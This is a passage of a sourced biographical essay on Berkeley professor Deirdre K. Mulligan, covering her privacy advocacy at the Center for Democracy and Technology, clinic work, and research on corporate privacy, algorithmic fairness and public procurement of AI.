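# Deirdre K. Mulligan: A Professional Biography

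## How did Mulligan enter internet policy and help start the Center for Democracy and Technology?

Deirdre K. Mulligan is an American lawyer and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on privacy, the design of technology and the governance of artificial intelligence. She began her career in Washington at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties and internet policy non-profit that she helped start in December 1994. She moved to Berkeley in 2001 and returned to Washington in 2023 to serve in the Biden White House.

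Mulligan graduated from Smith College in 1988 and earned her law degree from Georgetown University in 1994. During law school she worked for the Privacy and Technology Project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), where the career summary in the Daily Journal's *Public Policy for Privacy Rights* (2001) lists her as a law clerk from 1992 to 1994. The field was small and mostly male. Accepting a prize two decades later, she remembered a handful of other women and "a sea of men in black suits", according to Gabrielson (2016), in *Mulligan reflects on 2016 IAPP Leadership Award*.

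Mulligan told ACM (2024), the professional society for computing, that she studied law as a way to shape society and that her time at the ACLU turned her towards technology. She came to see both the design of technology and its regulation as tools for protecting civil liberties. She was recalling events from thirty years earlier, but she was making much the same argument to Congress by 1998, so hindsight can't explain all of her account.

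### The split at the Electronic Frontier Foundation

The Center grew out of a quarrel at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which Lotus software founder Mitch Kapor and Grateful Dead lyricist John Perry Barlow had started to defend the rights of computer users. Jerry Berman, a former ACLU lobbyist, ran its policy work in Washington. The FBI wanted a law requiring communications companies to redesign their networks so that its agents could easily carry out court-approved wiretaps. EFF had opposed the idea in 1991. Under Berman, it instead negotiated with the FBI, congressional staff and industry to remove what he considered the worst parts, and Congress passed the resulting bill in 1994 as the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act.

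Accounts of Berman's departure from EFF differ. The journalist Brock Meeks reported that the board had fired him in October for mismanaging the organisation and its money, though it alleged no impropriety. Berman called this "baloney" and suggested that he might have wanted to go, while EFF's new executive director described the parting as mutual. Meeks's reporting suggests that the firing was not punishment for the wiretap deal. *Changes in the Wind At EFF* (Meeks, 1994), which draws largely on unnamed insiders, says the board thought Berman had done an excellent job on the bill but was bothered by his management and by EFF's drift from a populist group towards Washington policy work.

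According to Meeks, EFF's entire policy staff resigned and went with Berman. Garfinkel (1995), in *A Hackers Group Is Hacked*, counted four people and named only Janlori Goldman, formerly of the ACLU's privacy project.

The new Center took seed money from AT&T, Bell Atlantic, Nynex, Apple and Microsoft. All but Nynex had been large donors to EFF. Meeks put their combined gifts for 1993 at $235,000 but could not find out how much they pledged to the Center. Three of the five were telephone companies, and the wiretap law authorised about $500 million of public money to reimburse phone companies for the work it required. Neither reporter alleged that donors had bought a policy position, although Garfinkel presented the corporate support as a consequence of EFF's willingness to negotiate.

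Critics thought EFF had become an insider deal-maker, and many of its own supporters online saw the compromise as a betrayal. Most of Washington's civil liberties groups had opposed the bill outright, and in January 1995 privacy advocates from a range of organisations met and vowed to fight the funding. Berman defended the compromise by arguing that the bill was the FBI director's top priority and that a Democratic Congress was unlikely to refuse President Clinton's own appointee, so the choice was between a bad law and a less bad one. Even Meeks, who disliked "inside baseball", conceded that the FBI would otherwise have got a worse bill.

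Mulligan's later testimony slightly supports Berman's side. The 1994 Act also required investigators to go to a judge, rather than just use a subpoena, to get the more revealing records of people's online communications. She called this a first small step and noted that the standard the judge applied was low. The Center continued to rely on negotiation, and the profile printed with Mulligan's *Internet Privacy* (2000) describes it as dedicated to building consensus among all parties.

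Neither Meeks nor Garfinkel mentioned Mulligan, who had only just finished law school, and nothing in their accounts connects her with the wiretap negotiations. This matters for the word "co-founder", which some accounts use of her. She herself told ACM that she "helped found" the Center, the biography below that interview has "helped start", and others place her on the founding staff. Berman led the new organisation and brought the money. Mulligan was staff counsel, the title she still held when she left in 2001. "Founding staff member" is the accurate description, and "co-founder" is fair only in the loose sense that she was there at the beginning. (She did chair the Center's board much later.)

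According to some short biographies, Mulligan also worked at EFF before the Center opened. The dates allow this only for a few months in 1994, in which case she could have been one of the unnamed staff who left with Berman. But neither the Daily Journal summary nor Mulligan's own account to ACM mentions EFF between the ACLU and the Center, so the EFF job is plausible but unconfirmed. She may instead have come to the Center through Goldman, who had moved from the ACLU project where Mulligan clerked, but this is a guess.

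### The diary on the server

On 26 March 1998 Mulligan spoke for the Center before a House Judiciary subcommittee. Her positions in these hearings were also the organisation's, and the two can rarely be separated. Barney Frank, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had suggested the hearing. He expected no bill that session but thought the next Congress might be ready for one, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Privacy in Electronic Communications* (2000). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, favoured self-regulation, in which companies set and enforce their own rules without a statute compelling them to. Its witness also mentioned that internet providers, senders of unsolicited email and privacy advocates had formed a working group on spam under the Center's auspices, an example of how Berman worked.

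Mulligan's main subject was the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), the 1986 law that sets when government may obtain emails and other electronic records. *Testimony of Deirdre Mulligan* (Mulligan, 1998) begins with its predecessor, the wiretap law of 1968. Under that law, police needed a court order based on probable cause to tap a phone, and could do so only for listed crimes and only when other methods would not work. They also had to record as little innocent conversation as possible and give notice afterwards.

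ECPA extended much of this to email and wireless calls, but with gaps. Any federal felony could justify intercepting an email. The statute had no rule to keep illegally obtained messages out of court. An ordinary search warrant, without the extra safeguards, was enough to obtain an unread message on a provider's server.

Beneath both laws Mulligan found five assumptions, some of which had gone badly out of date:

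- Messages on their way to someone and records stored with a third party raise different privacy concerns.
- Most electronic communications are fleeting.
- Private life happens at the ends of the network and not inside it.
- Government is the greatest threat to privacy.
- Transactional data, the by-product of routing a message or a call, contain little that is intimate.

When Congress passed ECPA, the internet had about 50,000 computers. By the time Mulligan testified, it had about 20 million, and people were storing their personal information on it.

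Mulligan used a diary as an example. When people kept one under the mattress or in a drawer, the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures, protected it. Police needed a warrant based on probable cause, a judge oversaw the process, and the owner received notice. A diary typed into a home computer had the same protection. But Mulligan argued that once the owner moved the file to rented space on a remote server, investigators could get it from the provider with only a court order and without notifying the owner. The law tied protection to where the diary was stored, so moving it reduced its protection even though its contents were the same and nobody had decided it deserved less privacy.

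How far the protection fell is less certain than the diary example suggests. Later in the same testimony, Mulligan said the rules for remotely stored records were probably unclear, and she thought a subpoena might be enough to obtain medical records on a leased server. Her medical example is in some ways more revealing, because different rules could apply to the same file over the course of a day. If the file was on the doctor's own computer, the doctor would learn of a search and could contest it, though federal law gave the patient no notice. While the file was being sent to a hospital, a search required a warrant, but neither the doctor nor the patient would hear of it beforehand.

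Mulligan also had a real case, that of Timothy R. McVeigh, a sailor with seventeen years in the US Navy (and no connection with the Oklahoma City bomber of the same name). McVeigh had sent an email from an AOL account to a civilian volunteer, who looked up the screen name and found a profile of a gay man called Tim in Honolulu who worked for the military. She told her husband, a Navy officer, and the information eventually reached the Navy's lawyers. A Navy paralegal then phoned AOL's customer service, without a warrant, court order, subpoena or McVeigh's consent, and AOL told him who the subscriber was. The Navy moved to discharge McVeigh, but a federal court stopped the discharge with a preliminary injunction in January 1998.

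Mulligan used the case to show how weak ECPA's enforcement provisions were. The Navy argued that AOL, not the government, had the duty to withhold the name. AOL said it had not known it was talking to a government agent, which might have been a complete defence because the statute penalised only knowing or intentional violations. ECPA itself might not have stopped the Navy from using what it had learned. If a private person had made the same call, AOL could have answered legally, because the law restricted what providers told the government about their subscribers but let them tell anyone else anything except the contents of messages.

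Mulligan wanted Congress to set a higher standard for access to transactional data, reconsider which records police could get as ordinary business records, and re-examine whether private companies needed limits on their use of personal information. She also wanted an independent privacy body with expertise and institutional memory, because the country dealt with privacy one crisis at a time. Her less conventional proposals were encryption and other protective technology, and joint work with other governments, companies and public interest groups. She argued that American law might not protect a citizen's data in another country, whereas encryption works whatever the local law is.

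### Statute, self-regulation and code

In her 1998 House testimony, Mulligan was cautious about private companies, and proposed re-examining the need for limits without asking for them. Congress acted first on children's privacy. On 23 September 1998 Mulligan testified to a Senate subcommittee on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) prepared the agency's *Protection of Children's Privacy on the World Wide Web* (1998) for the same hearing. The bill required websites to give notice of their practices and to get a parent's consent before dealing with children aged 12 and under. Congress passed it that year. Mulligan later treated it as a model, partly because Congress had left the FTC some flexibility over the details and so had not frozen the technology in place.

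The debate over adults' online privacy centred on a 1999 survey of commercial websites by Georgetown researchers. They found that many sites now mentioned privacy, but fewer than one in ten gave the full set of notices that industry's own programmes called for. At a hearing that July, the House Commerce Committee's *Electronic Commerce* (1999), the Republican chairman called the results impressive, while Edward Markey, a Democrat, gave the industry a failing grade. The FTC recommended no legislation. Mulligan brought the subcommittee the Center's own report, which was closer to Markey's view.

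When Mulligan testified to a Senate subcommittee about the FTC's budget and powers in February 2000, she had evidence beyond the survey. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Reauthorization of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)* (2002) contains both her spoken and her written statements. TRUSTe, which awarded privacy seals to websites, had about 1,000 members, while there were some three million commercial sites. The Center had also tested online advertising companies' opt-out features and found that those at Flycast and Matchlogic did not work. Matchlogic was also displaying an expired TRUSTe seal. These spot checks covered only a few firms and did not measure the whole industry, but they weakened the case for relying on company promises alone.

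DoubleClick worried her most. The company placed identifiers on people's computers to track people from site to site, and it had said that it could not and would not link these records to names. Then it bought Abacus, a database of consumer purchases, and acknowledged that it intended to link the records to names. The Center started a campaign on 1 February, and within three days 13,000 people had used the Center's website to opt out of DoubleClick's tracking.

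A serious objection to all this was that people often trade their data happily. Billy Tauzin, who chaired the 1999 hearing, pointed to a company that had offered 10,000 free computers in return for detailed personal information and drew over half a million applications within days. Mulligan did not dispute that people willingly hand over information when they want something. She was concerned about what happened to it afterwards, and she thought the bargain failed altogether with advertising networks because most people did not know they existed. With two minutes left, Senator John Ashcroft wondered aloud whether businesses might give discounts to customers who agreed to join a database, but he did not wait for an answer.

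By then she wanted to divide the work of protecting privacy among statute, self-regulation and technical design. Statute would set an enforceable minimum, requiring companies to get consent before reusing information for a new purpose and extending Fourth Amendment protection to personal data on the network. Self-regulation would let good companies compete to exceed that minimum. Technical design mattered because, as Mulligan (2000) said in *Prepared Testimony of Deirdre Mulligan*, the rules that govern society are increasingly "embodied in computer code". Whether a product keeps data on its owner's machine or on a distant server, and for how long, determines much of the owner's privacy before lawyers are involved.

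The technical part was the least developed. Her main example besides encryption was the Platform for Privacy Preferences, a standard that would let a browser compare a site's practices with its user's wishes. It had been under development in 1998, and in 2000 she still hoped such tools would reach the market. The legislative part was also unfinished. She called several pending bills a good starting point without choosing among them, and left open when information counts as identifiable and what the remedies should be. But she now called legislation an essential element. The version of her testimony that the Center for Democracy and Technology (2000) posted, dated the day before the hearing, lacks that statement and the whole section on Congress, so it makes her position seem milder than it was.

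Later in 2000 the FTC changed its mind and recommended a privacy statute. FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest* reports that Berman told the Senate Commerce Committee that legislation was needed for a consistent standard and should support self-regulation and technical tools. The article described a law as unlikely that term. In January 2001 Mulligan took up her post at Berkeley.

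## What did she build and lead at Berkeley?

Mulligan's new job was to run the Samuelson Law, Technology and Public Policy Clinic, which had just opened at Berkeley's law school. In a law school clinic, students do legal work for real clients while faculty supervise them. Hall (2026), in *Looking Back (and Ahead!) at the Samuelson Clinic's 25th Anniversary*, calls clinics part classroom, part law office and part public-interest institution. Hall is friendly to the clinic, since Mulligan supervised his research grant when he was a doctoral student.

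Pamela Samuelson, a Berkeley law professor known for her work on copyright, and her husband Robert Glushko endowed the clinic with $2 million. Their money came from Commerce One, an e-commerce company that had bought a start-up Glushko co-founded. Commerce One's shares soared after it went public in 1999. When Berkeley announced the clinic on 24 April 2000, the Markle Foundation (2000) added $300,000 to help start it. Kaplan (2001) reported in the New York Times that Mitch Kapor, the co-founder of EFF, gave another $300,000.

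Samuelson told Kaplan that Congress asked what Silicon Valley wanted whenever a high-tech issue came up, and she thought the public needed its own institution in those debates. She did not see herself as a champion of the little guy, but said she wanted to strike a balance because established interests were already good at getting their message out. UC Berkeley (2000) made grander claims, promising "a moral voice and public conscience for Silicon Valley" and calling the clinic the first of its kind. The latter claim was exaggerated, because Harvard had run a similar programme since 1998.

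So others conceived and funded the clinic, and its founders had outlined its work before Mulligan arrived. The Markle Foundation's list of possible projects included advising libraries and non-profits on free speech and privacy, helping artists with copyright, and challenging websites that secretly tracked their users. The last was close to her own campaign against DoubleClick that spring. Still, "founding director", the title most biographies give her, is fair. The foundation had expected the clinic to take clients from autumn 2000, but according to Kaplan it opened only in early 2001, with a full-time director.

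Under the plan Kaplan described, students could draft model legislation, help individuals sue companies and government agencies, and file friend-of-the-court briefs, in which outsiders to a case advise the judges. That September the clinic hosted a national forum for technology law clinics and public interest programmes, as UC Berkeley's *Law and Technology Forum* (2001) announced. One topic was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law behind the clinic's best-documented case.

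### The researchers who called their lawyers first

The Act bans people from bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, even if they don't intend to copy anything. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office.

In September 2005 Alex Halderman, a graduate student at Princeton, found serious security flaws in two copy-protection programs that Sony BMG and other record companies were shipping on music CDs. One of them, XCP, included a rootkit, a tool that hides files and running programs from the computer's owner. Malicious software that exploited the rootkit spread within days after it became public. The other program, MediaMax, sometimes installed itself even after the user had clicked "decline".

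For about a month, Halderman and his supervisor, Edward Felten, told nobody but their lawyers. They did not warn Sony BMG or the public, and people went on playing the discs. Both men had reason to be careful. Felten had faced legal threats after he and colleagues broke a music industry watermark in 2000, and the maker of MediaMax had threatened Halderman over a paper in 2003.

That December, Mulligan and a student, Aaron Perzanowski, filed a request for an exemption on behalf of the two researchers (Felten and Halderman, 2005). Perzanowski also argued for it at a hearing in Washington (U.S. Copyright Office, *Public Hearing on Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, 2006). He had spent a year and a half advising the researchers under Mulligan's supervision. He told the panel he would prefer that Felten "never have to speak to me again", although the work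 had been a wonderful education.

The copyright owners argued that the Act already had an exception for security testing, so the researchers needed no further protection. Perzanowski replied that the exception required the copyright holder's authorisation and favoured keeping the results quiet, so it was little use to academics who wanted to warn the public. He admitted that if anyone sued Felten, the clinic would argue the opposite, and he was sure the copyright owners would reverse their argument too.

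The Librarian granted an exemption, one of six, which ran from November 2006 to October 2009. The final wording, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, let people bypass the protection on such CDs solely to test, investigate or correct security flaws in good faith. Mondaq, a legal news service, traced it to the Princeton proposal and read it as covering ordinary consumers as well as researchers. The exemption was narrower than the request, which had also defended making backups and moving music to other devices. It covered only CDs, so it did not protect researchers who found similar flaws in the protection on other media.

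Perzanowski later became a law professor at the University of Michigan, according to his *Curriculum vitae*. The clinic's first fellow, Jennifer Urban, became the first chair of the board of California's privacy agency in 2021, according to her official biography, *Jennifer M. Urban*. Samuelson had wanted to bring idealistic students into the field, and these two stayed in it, though their success can't show how the clinic's training worked for everyone else.

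### Breach notices

In 2002 California became the first state to require organisations to tell people when a security breach exposes their sensitive personal data, and more than 45 states later followed. Joe Simitian, then a member of the State Assembly, carried one of the two matching bills. Carson (2012) reports in *California Sen. Joe Simitian hopes others pick up the privacy torch* that Simitian sought Mulligan's advice while he was still gathering facts and holding hearings. Carson does not describe the advice, and Mulligan gave Simitian the credit, so it would be wrong to call her an author of the law.

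The clinic later studied how security breach notification laws affected companies internally. TRUST's *CSO Perspective on Security Breach Notification Laws* (2007) describes how the clinic's researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed several chief information security officers from different industries. TRUST, a computer security research centre funded by the National Science Foundation, paid for part of the work. Schneier's *Security-Breach Notification Laws* (2007) quotes the main findings. The security officers said that the duty to notify had given them the power to bring in new access controls, auditing and encryption, and that news of breaches elsewhere kept their colleagues alert.

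This is useful evidence about how the laws could work, but it comes from a small group of people who had gained standing because of the laws. It also can't show whether customers were any safer. Mulligan spoke at a Berkeley symposium on that question in March 2009. TRUST's *Do Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2009) reported that the laws had made the public more aware and exposed poor security, but that their other benefits were unclear.

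The clinic also recommended a standard format for the letters and a central clearinghouse to which organisations would report every breach. The Office of Senator Joe Simitian cited both recommendations in promoting a follow-up bill in 2009. According to the Office of Senator Joe Simitian's *SB 24* (2011), Governor Schwarzenegger vetoed three versions, in 2008, 2009 and 2010, before Governor Jerry Brown signed the fourth on 31 August 2011. By Carson's account, the new law set the core contents of a notice and required a copy for the state attorney general when a breach affected more than 500 people. These provisions matched most of the first recommendation and a weaker form of the second. Mulligan had left the clinic by the time the law was signed.

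### Reading the voting machine manuals

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to examine the state's electronic voting systems. Some teams read the source code, others tried to break into the machines, and another group tested whether voters with disabilities could use them. Mulligan worked on the document review. The California Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions About Secretary of State Debra Bowen's Top-To-Bottom Review* (2007) explains that this part of the project would examine the manufacturers' documentation, the federal laboratories' test reports and the results of earlier state tests for information about security, accuracy, usability and ballot secrecy.

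Nine people, including Hall, did this work in small teams. Halderman, Mulligan's client in the CD case, worked on the source code. Mulligan already had some background in the subject, as she was also a principal investigator at ACCURATE, a research centre on voting technology funded by the National Science Foundation.

On 3 August 2007, after a public hearing on the whole review, Bowen withdrew her approval of systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, then reapproved them on stricter conditions. The California Secretary of State published the documentation reports alongside those of the other teams. Mulligan contributed to the result, but the size of her contribution can't be measured.

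### The move to the School of Information

Mulligan arrived in 2001 as an acting clinical professor. By May 2007 she was a full clinical professor, and before she left the law school she also became its director of clinical programs. She moved to the School of Information in 2008, according to *Deirdre Mulligan*, a biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The school combines computing, social science, law and design.

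A study that year of San Francisco's street cameras gives some idea of what the move changed. The city had begun installing cameras in high-crime areas in 2005, and by 2008 it had seventy-one. The Police Commission had barred live monitoring because of privacy concerns, so staff looked at recordings only after a suspected crime. That made it hard to notice when a camera had stopped working, and nobody had defined what would count as success.

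The commission asked for an evaluation, and Mulligan led the team. King, Mulligan and Raphael (2008) presented the work in *CITRIS Evaluation of the SF Community Safety Camera Program*. They came from three parts of the university: Jennifer King was at the Samuelson Clinic, Mulligan at her new school, and Steven Raphael, who did the statistics, at the school of public policy. The team interviewed more than thirty people, visited Los Angeles and Chicago, and analysed nearly 60,000 crime reports. Slack describes the method in *CITRIS helps City of San Francisco Evaluate Community Safety Camera Program*. Raphael calculated the average daily number of crimes around each camera, by type of crime and by distance, and compared the figures with those from before the cameras were installed.

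Violent crime did not fall. Burglary and car theft did not change significantly, and at best the cameras moved these crimes nearby. But pickpocketing, purse-snatching and thefts from cars fell by 20 to 30 per cent within 100 feet of a camera. Comparing crime at different distances from the cameras is better than a before-and-after count, because a general drop in crime should also appear beyond the cameras' view. Footage also helped police charge a suspect in at least six cases. The team's most important criticism was that three separate city bodies shared the programme and nobody was in charge of it. The city then handed it to the police department.

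At the clinic, Mulligan had mostly worked for clients, whose interests decided which side she argued. In San Francisco, where opinion on the cameras was evenly divided, her team produced a result that neither side would have produced. I would not overstate the contrast, though, because the clinic had already done its own research on breach notices, and King was still based there.

In early 2009, Slack called Mulligan an assistant professor, usually the first tenure-track rank in the United States, so she seems to have given up a senior teaching title for a junior research one. She was an associate professor by about 2015, when her book on corporate privacy with Kenneth Bamberger came out. RSA Conference's *Deirdre Mulligan*, a biography from 2017 or later, still gives that rank. By 2021 she was a professor in both the School of Information and the law school, according to the Berkeley Center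 for Law & Technology's *BCLT Faculty*. She was therefore promoted to full professor between 2017 and 2021.

She had stayed connected to the law school throughout as a faculty director of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology (BCLT), which runs research and teaching on technology law. The title is less selective than it sounds, since the centre counts all 18 of the law school's full-time technology faculty as directors.

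Mulligan also led the Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Working Group with her colleague Jenna Burrell. "Opacity" here means the difficulty of seeing how an algorithm reaches its results. The group aimed to put human values at the centre of how people design and use technical systems, and it gave Berkeley a standing forum for questions Mulligan was studying in her own research.

### Boards and commissions

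Mulligan's outside posts began with privacy and security and later reached AI. At TRUST, which joined Berkeley with Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Stanford and Vanderbilt, she led the policy work. From 2003 to 2014 she and the computer scientist Fred Schneider chaired a board of academics that advised Microsoft on trustworthy computing, as CITRIS's *Deirdre Mulligan* records. She held several other posts before 2023:

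- The Global Network Initiative works to protect free expression and privacy, in particular when governments try to use technology companies for censorship or surveillance. Mulligan was a founding member.
- AI100 is a project to study the effects of artificial intelligence over a hundred years. She was a founding member of its standing committee.
- The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, brings them together with academics and civil society groups to work on responsible AI. She sat on its founding board.
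- Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission advises the city on surveillance technology and privacy. She was one of its first commissioners.
- The Information Science and Technology Study Group advises DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. She joined in 2017 for a three-year term, the first lawyer in the group's thirty years.

These titles show who wanted her advice, though not what came of it.

She also returned to the Center for Democracy and Technology, this time as chair of its board. She held that post by about 2015 and had become chair emeritus by 2021. According to the IAPP biography, she was at the same time a fellow of EFF, which the Center had split from in 1994.

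## What did her research find and argue, from corporate privacy to AI?

In Washington, Mulligan had told Congress that companies' privacy promises needed the backing of a statute. Congress never passed a general privacy statute, yet more and more American companies appointed chief privacy officers, the executives responsible for how a company handles personal data. Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, a professor at Berkeley's law school, set out to learn what these officers did and why their employers listened.

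Bamberger and Mulligan published the American results in 2011 in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*. They wrote that no one since 1994 had made a sustained study of how companies managed privacy. They interviewed chief privacy officers whose peers had identified them as leaders. In *Privacy in Europe* (2013), they described the member states of the European Union as a natural comparison because they had regulated privacy in different ways. Their book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), covers the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. In IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*, Mulligan said they had done "scores of interviews", some of them with engineers, lawyers, advocates and regulators.

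The two authors largely accepted the critics' view that American privacy law was weak, incomplete and confusing on paper. But the privacy officers they met had real influence inside their companies, and worried less about notices and consent forms than about whether a product would violate customers' expectations. In the book's comparison, American and German companies had the strongest practices, although the two countries regulate privacy very differently. French and Spanish companies tended to focus on procedures for showing compliance.

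Bamberger and Mulligan's explanation was that a broad legal duty, enforced by an active regulator, can lead a company to do more to protect privacy than a precise rule would. A company can hand a precise rule to its lawyers as a checklist. The FTC instead had a general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, so companies could not be sure what it would object to next. Advocates, the press and breach notices added to the pressure. Companies therefore needed someone senior who could anticipate problems and change a product before its launch. The argument fits Mulligan's earlier praise for the flexible children's privacy law.

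Five countries are too few to separate the effect of broad law from everything else that differs between them. "Strong practice" here means having a well-placed privacy officer and including privacy reviews in ordinary business decisions, and a company can do both and still collect enormous amounts of data. The first interviewees had a reputation for doing the job well, and they were describing their own importance. The European results describe the rules before the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018.

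In 2016 the IAPP, the privacy profession's association, gave both authors Privacy Leadership Awards, according to IAPP's *Digging deeper into privacy on the ground*. "They missed you," Mulligan told privacy professionals, referring to the debates about law on the books that had overlooked their role.

### Did the engineers hear about it?

Ari Waldman, then at New York Law School, studied whether the privacy officers' ideas reached the people who built the products. In *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2017), he accepted that empowered privacy officers were pushing their companies to take privacy seriously, but argued that they could not by themselves make it part of a company's routines. He interviewed engineers and other technologists, as well as lawyers who drafted privacy notices, and found among them a narrow idea of privacy that played little part in design.

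Both pictures can be true, because a company can give its privacy officer a place among senior management while its programmers hardly ever hear from her. Waldman presented his work as an extension of theirs and thanked them in print, writing "I stand on their shoulders". Still, his results undercut the most hopeful reading of the book, that a company with a strong privacy officer will make products that respect privacy. His later book, *Industry Unbound*, is harsher and treats much corporate privacy work as a performance that leaves data collection intact.

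Mulligan's own work also turned to the role of designers. In *Bringing Design to the Privacy Table* (2019), Wong and Mulligan argued that designers should do more for privacy than solve known problems. Some companies now employ specialist privacy engineers. Samarin, Narla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 of them in the United States and found that their responsibilities, skills and place in the organisation varied widely.

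### What "fair" means

Waldman's engineers had to turn a legal value into working software, and could lose much of its meaning in the process. Mulligan's work on AI started from the same problem, with fairness as the main case. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) argued that people from different fields were using "fairness" to mean different things and then quarrelling over the results. Its main example was COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether someone accused or convicted of a crime will offend again.

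In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among people with no new arrest in the following two years, the tool had labelled black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. ProPublica called this unfair. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the tool was fair because a given score meant the same chance of re-arrest whatever a person's race.

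A made-up example shows how both could be right about the numbers. Suppose a tool has only two ratings, and in every group 60 per cent of people rated high are arrested again, against 20 per cent of those rated low. The tool is then fair in the sense Northpointe defended.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People rated high-risk, out of 100 | 50 | 25 |
| People with a new arrest | 40 | 30 |
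| People with no new arrest | 60 | 70 |
| Of these, people rated high-risk | 20 (33%) | 10 (14%) |

The ratings mean the same thing in both groups, but among people who are not arrested, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to have a high rating. To make those error rates equal, the designer would have to let the ratings mean different things in the two groups. When the groups' arrest rates differ, no imperfect tool can have both equal error rates and ratings that mean the same thing in each group, except in special cases. The arrest rates are themselves suspect, because police have watched some neighbourhoods much more closely than others.

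Mulligan and her co-authors did not pick a winner. A judge needs scores with a consistent meaning, while an arrested person wants a low risk of a false alarm. They also separated these statistical measures from what other fields mean by fairness:

- Philosophers ask whether fairness lies in a person's character, in duties or in consequences, and how far a just society should make up for bad luck.
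- American discrimination law covers both treating people differently because of a trait such as race and using a neutral rule that hits one group harder without good reason. Due process adds a right to see the evidence and answer it.
- Social scientists ask how society made the groups and their unequal chances in the first place. On this view, race is not a variable that an analyst can simply delete.

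Mulligan and colleagues used a hypothetical model to show that a system can satisfy a statistical measure of fairness and still be unfair. The model accepts 80 per cent of men on their merits. Its designer could match that rate for women by drawing a random number from one to ten for each woman and rejecting her on a nine or a ten. The acceptance rates would be equal, but the procedure would be absurd because it ignores the women's merits. They concluded that such measures work best as tests for particular kinds of unfairness.

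They also questioned whether the tool was the right thing to evaluate. In research by the sociologist Angèle Christin, some probation officers adjusted the information they entered until the score matched their own opinion, and a senior judge said he did not look at the numbers. In such a courtroom, a fair score does little to guarantee fair decisions. If the goal is to get people to appear for trial, texting them a reminder of the date might help more than either version of the score.

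To help teams notice these differences early, the four authors wrote a set of questions under six headings, including what fairness is for, whom it protects and who might violate it. They applied the questions to the COMPAS dispute after the fact. This showed that the questions can clarify a past dispute, but a team with a deadline would still have to choose between the answers.

### Buying software as making policy

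The seller of a system often makes the choices built into it. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis challenged a judge's use of COMPAS in sentencing him, partly because of its use of gender. The state's courts could not establish how COMPAS used gender. When the case reached the US Supreme Court in 2017, the federal government conceded that the use of gender raised a serious constitutional question. It still advised the Court not to hear the case, partly because nobody knew how COMPAS used gender, and the Court declined to hear it.

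In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin had ever discussed the question, and concluded that it had left the decision to the vendor. They thought this was common. They cite a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about how its developers had made it.

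Mulligan and Bamberger's clearest example dates from 2002, when the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery shops that served East African Muslim communities from accepting food stamps. A computer system had flagged large purchases made minutes apart and bills for even dollar amounts as signs of fraud. The patterns had innocent explanations. Women often shopped together, families without cars bought a lot at once, and some customers bought a whole goat to freeze. Customers also ordered halal meat by the dollar rather than by the pound. The system's designers had assumed that honest shoppers everywhere behave alike. Mulligan and Bamberger argued that choosing between one model for everybody and separate models for different communities was a policy decision.

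American law treats such decisions very differently depending on how an agency makes them. If an agency writes a regulation, it must usually publish a draft, take comments and give reasons, and a court can strike the result down as "arbitrary and capricious". If it buys a product, the rules mostly concern price and fair competition, and usually only a losing bidder can complain. Mulligan and Bamberger wanted agencies to follow the first kind of process whenever a system's design settles a question of policy. An agency would have to understand the choice, justify it and let the public see it. They did not ask for hearings on software that only automates office work.

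Mulligan and Bamberger acknowledged that agencies buy software because they lack the people to build or judge it, and proposed shared teams of experts modelled on two federal technology groups, the US Digital Service and 18F. That proposal looks weaker since 2025, when the Trump administration closed 18F and turned the Digital Service into part of Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. Agencies still rely on vendors. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) quotes a US senator's statement that federal agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors, and reports that experts think the share is higher in state and local government. Tech Policy Press' *Want accountable AI in government?* adds that some AI tools may reach local governments without going through the usual bidding, so better procurement rules would miss them.

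### The documents nobody opens

Even a well-informed buyer can't settle everything in advance, because the people who use a system will find mistakes its designers did not foresee. Mulligan's answer was contestability, people's ability to question and challenge how a system reaches its results. Tad Hirsch and colleagues had already proposed it as a design goal in 2017, after working on software for assessing psychotherapists. In *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan applied it to doctors, lawyers and other professionals.

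At the time, many researchers and regulators hoped explanations would make AI systems accountable. Kluttz and colleagues thought this approach was too passive. A model may use 500 factors, so an explanation must omit most of them, and the evidence that explanations improve decisions was mixed. People who disagreed with a result also had to go outside the system, for example by filing an appeal. Kluttz and colleagues wanted people to be able to disagree within the system and, by doing so, change what it did next.

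Mulligan and Kluttz (2019) used lawyers as their test case in *AI, Professionals, and Professional Work*. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, which may number in the millions. With predictive coding, lawyers label a sample and the software learns from the labels to rank the rest. The paper describes interviews with the companies that sell these systems and the lawyers who decide whether and how to use them.

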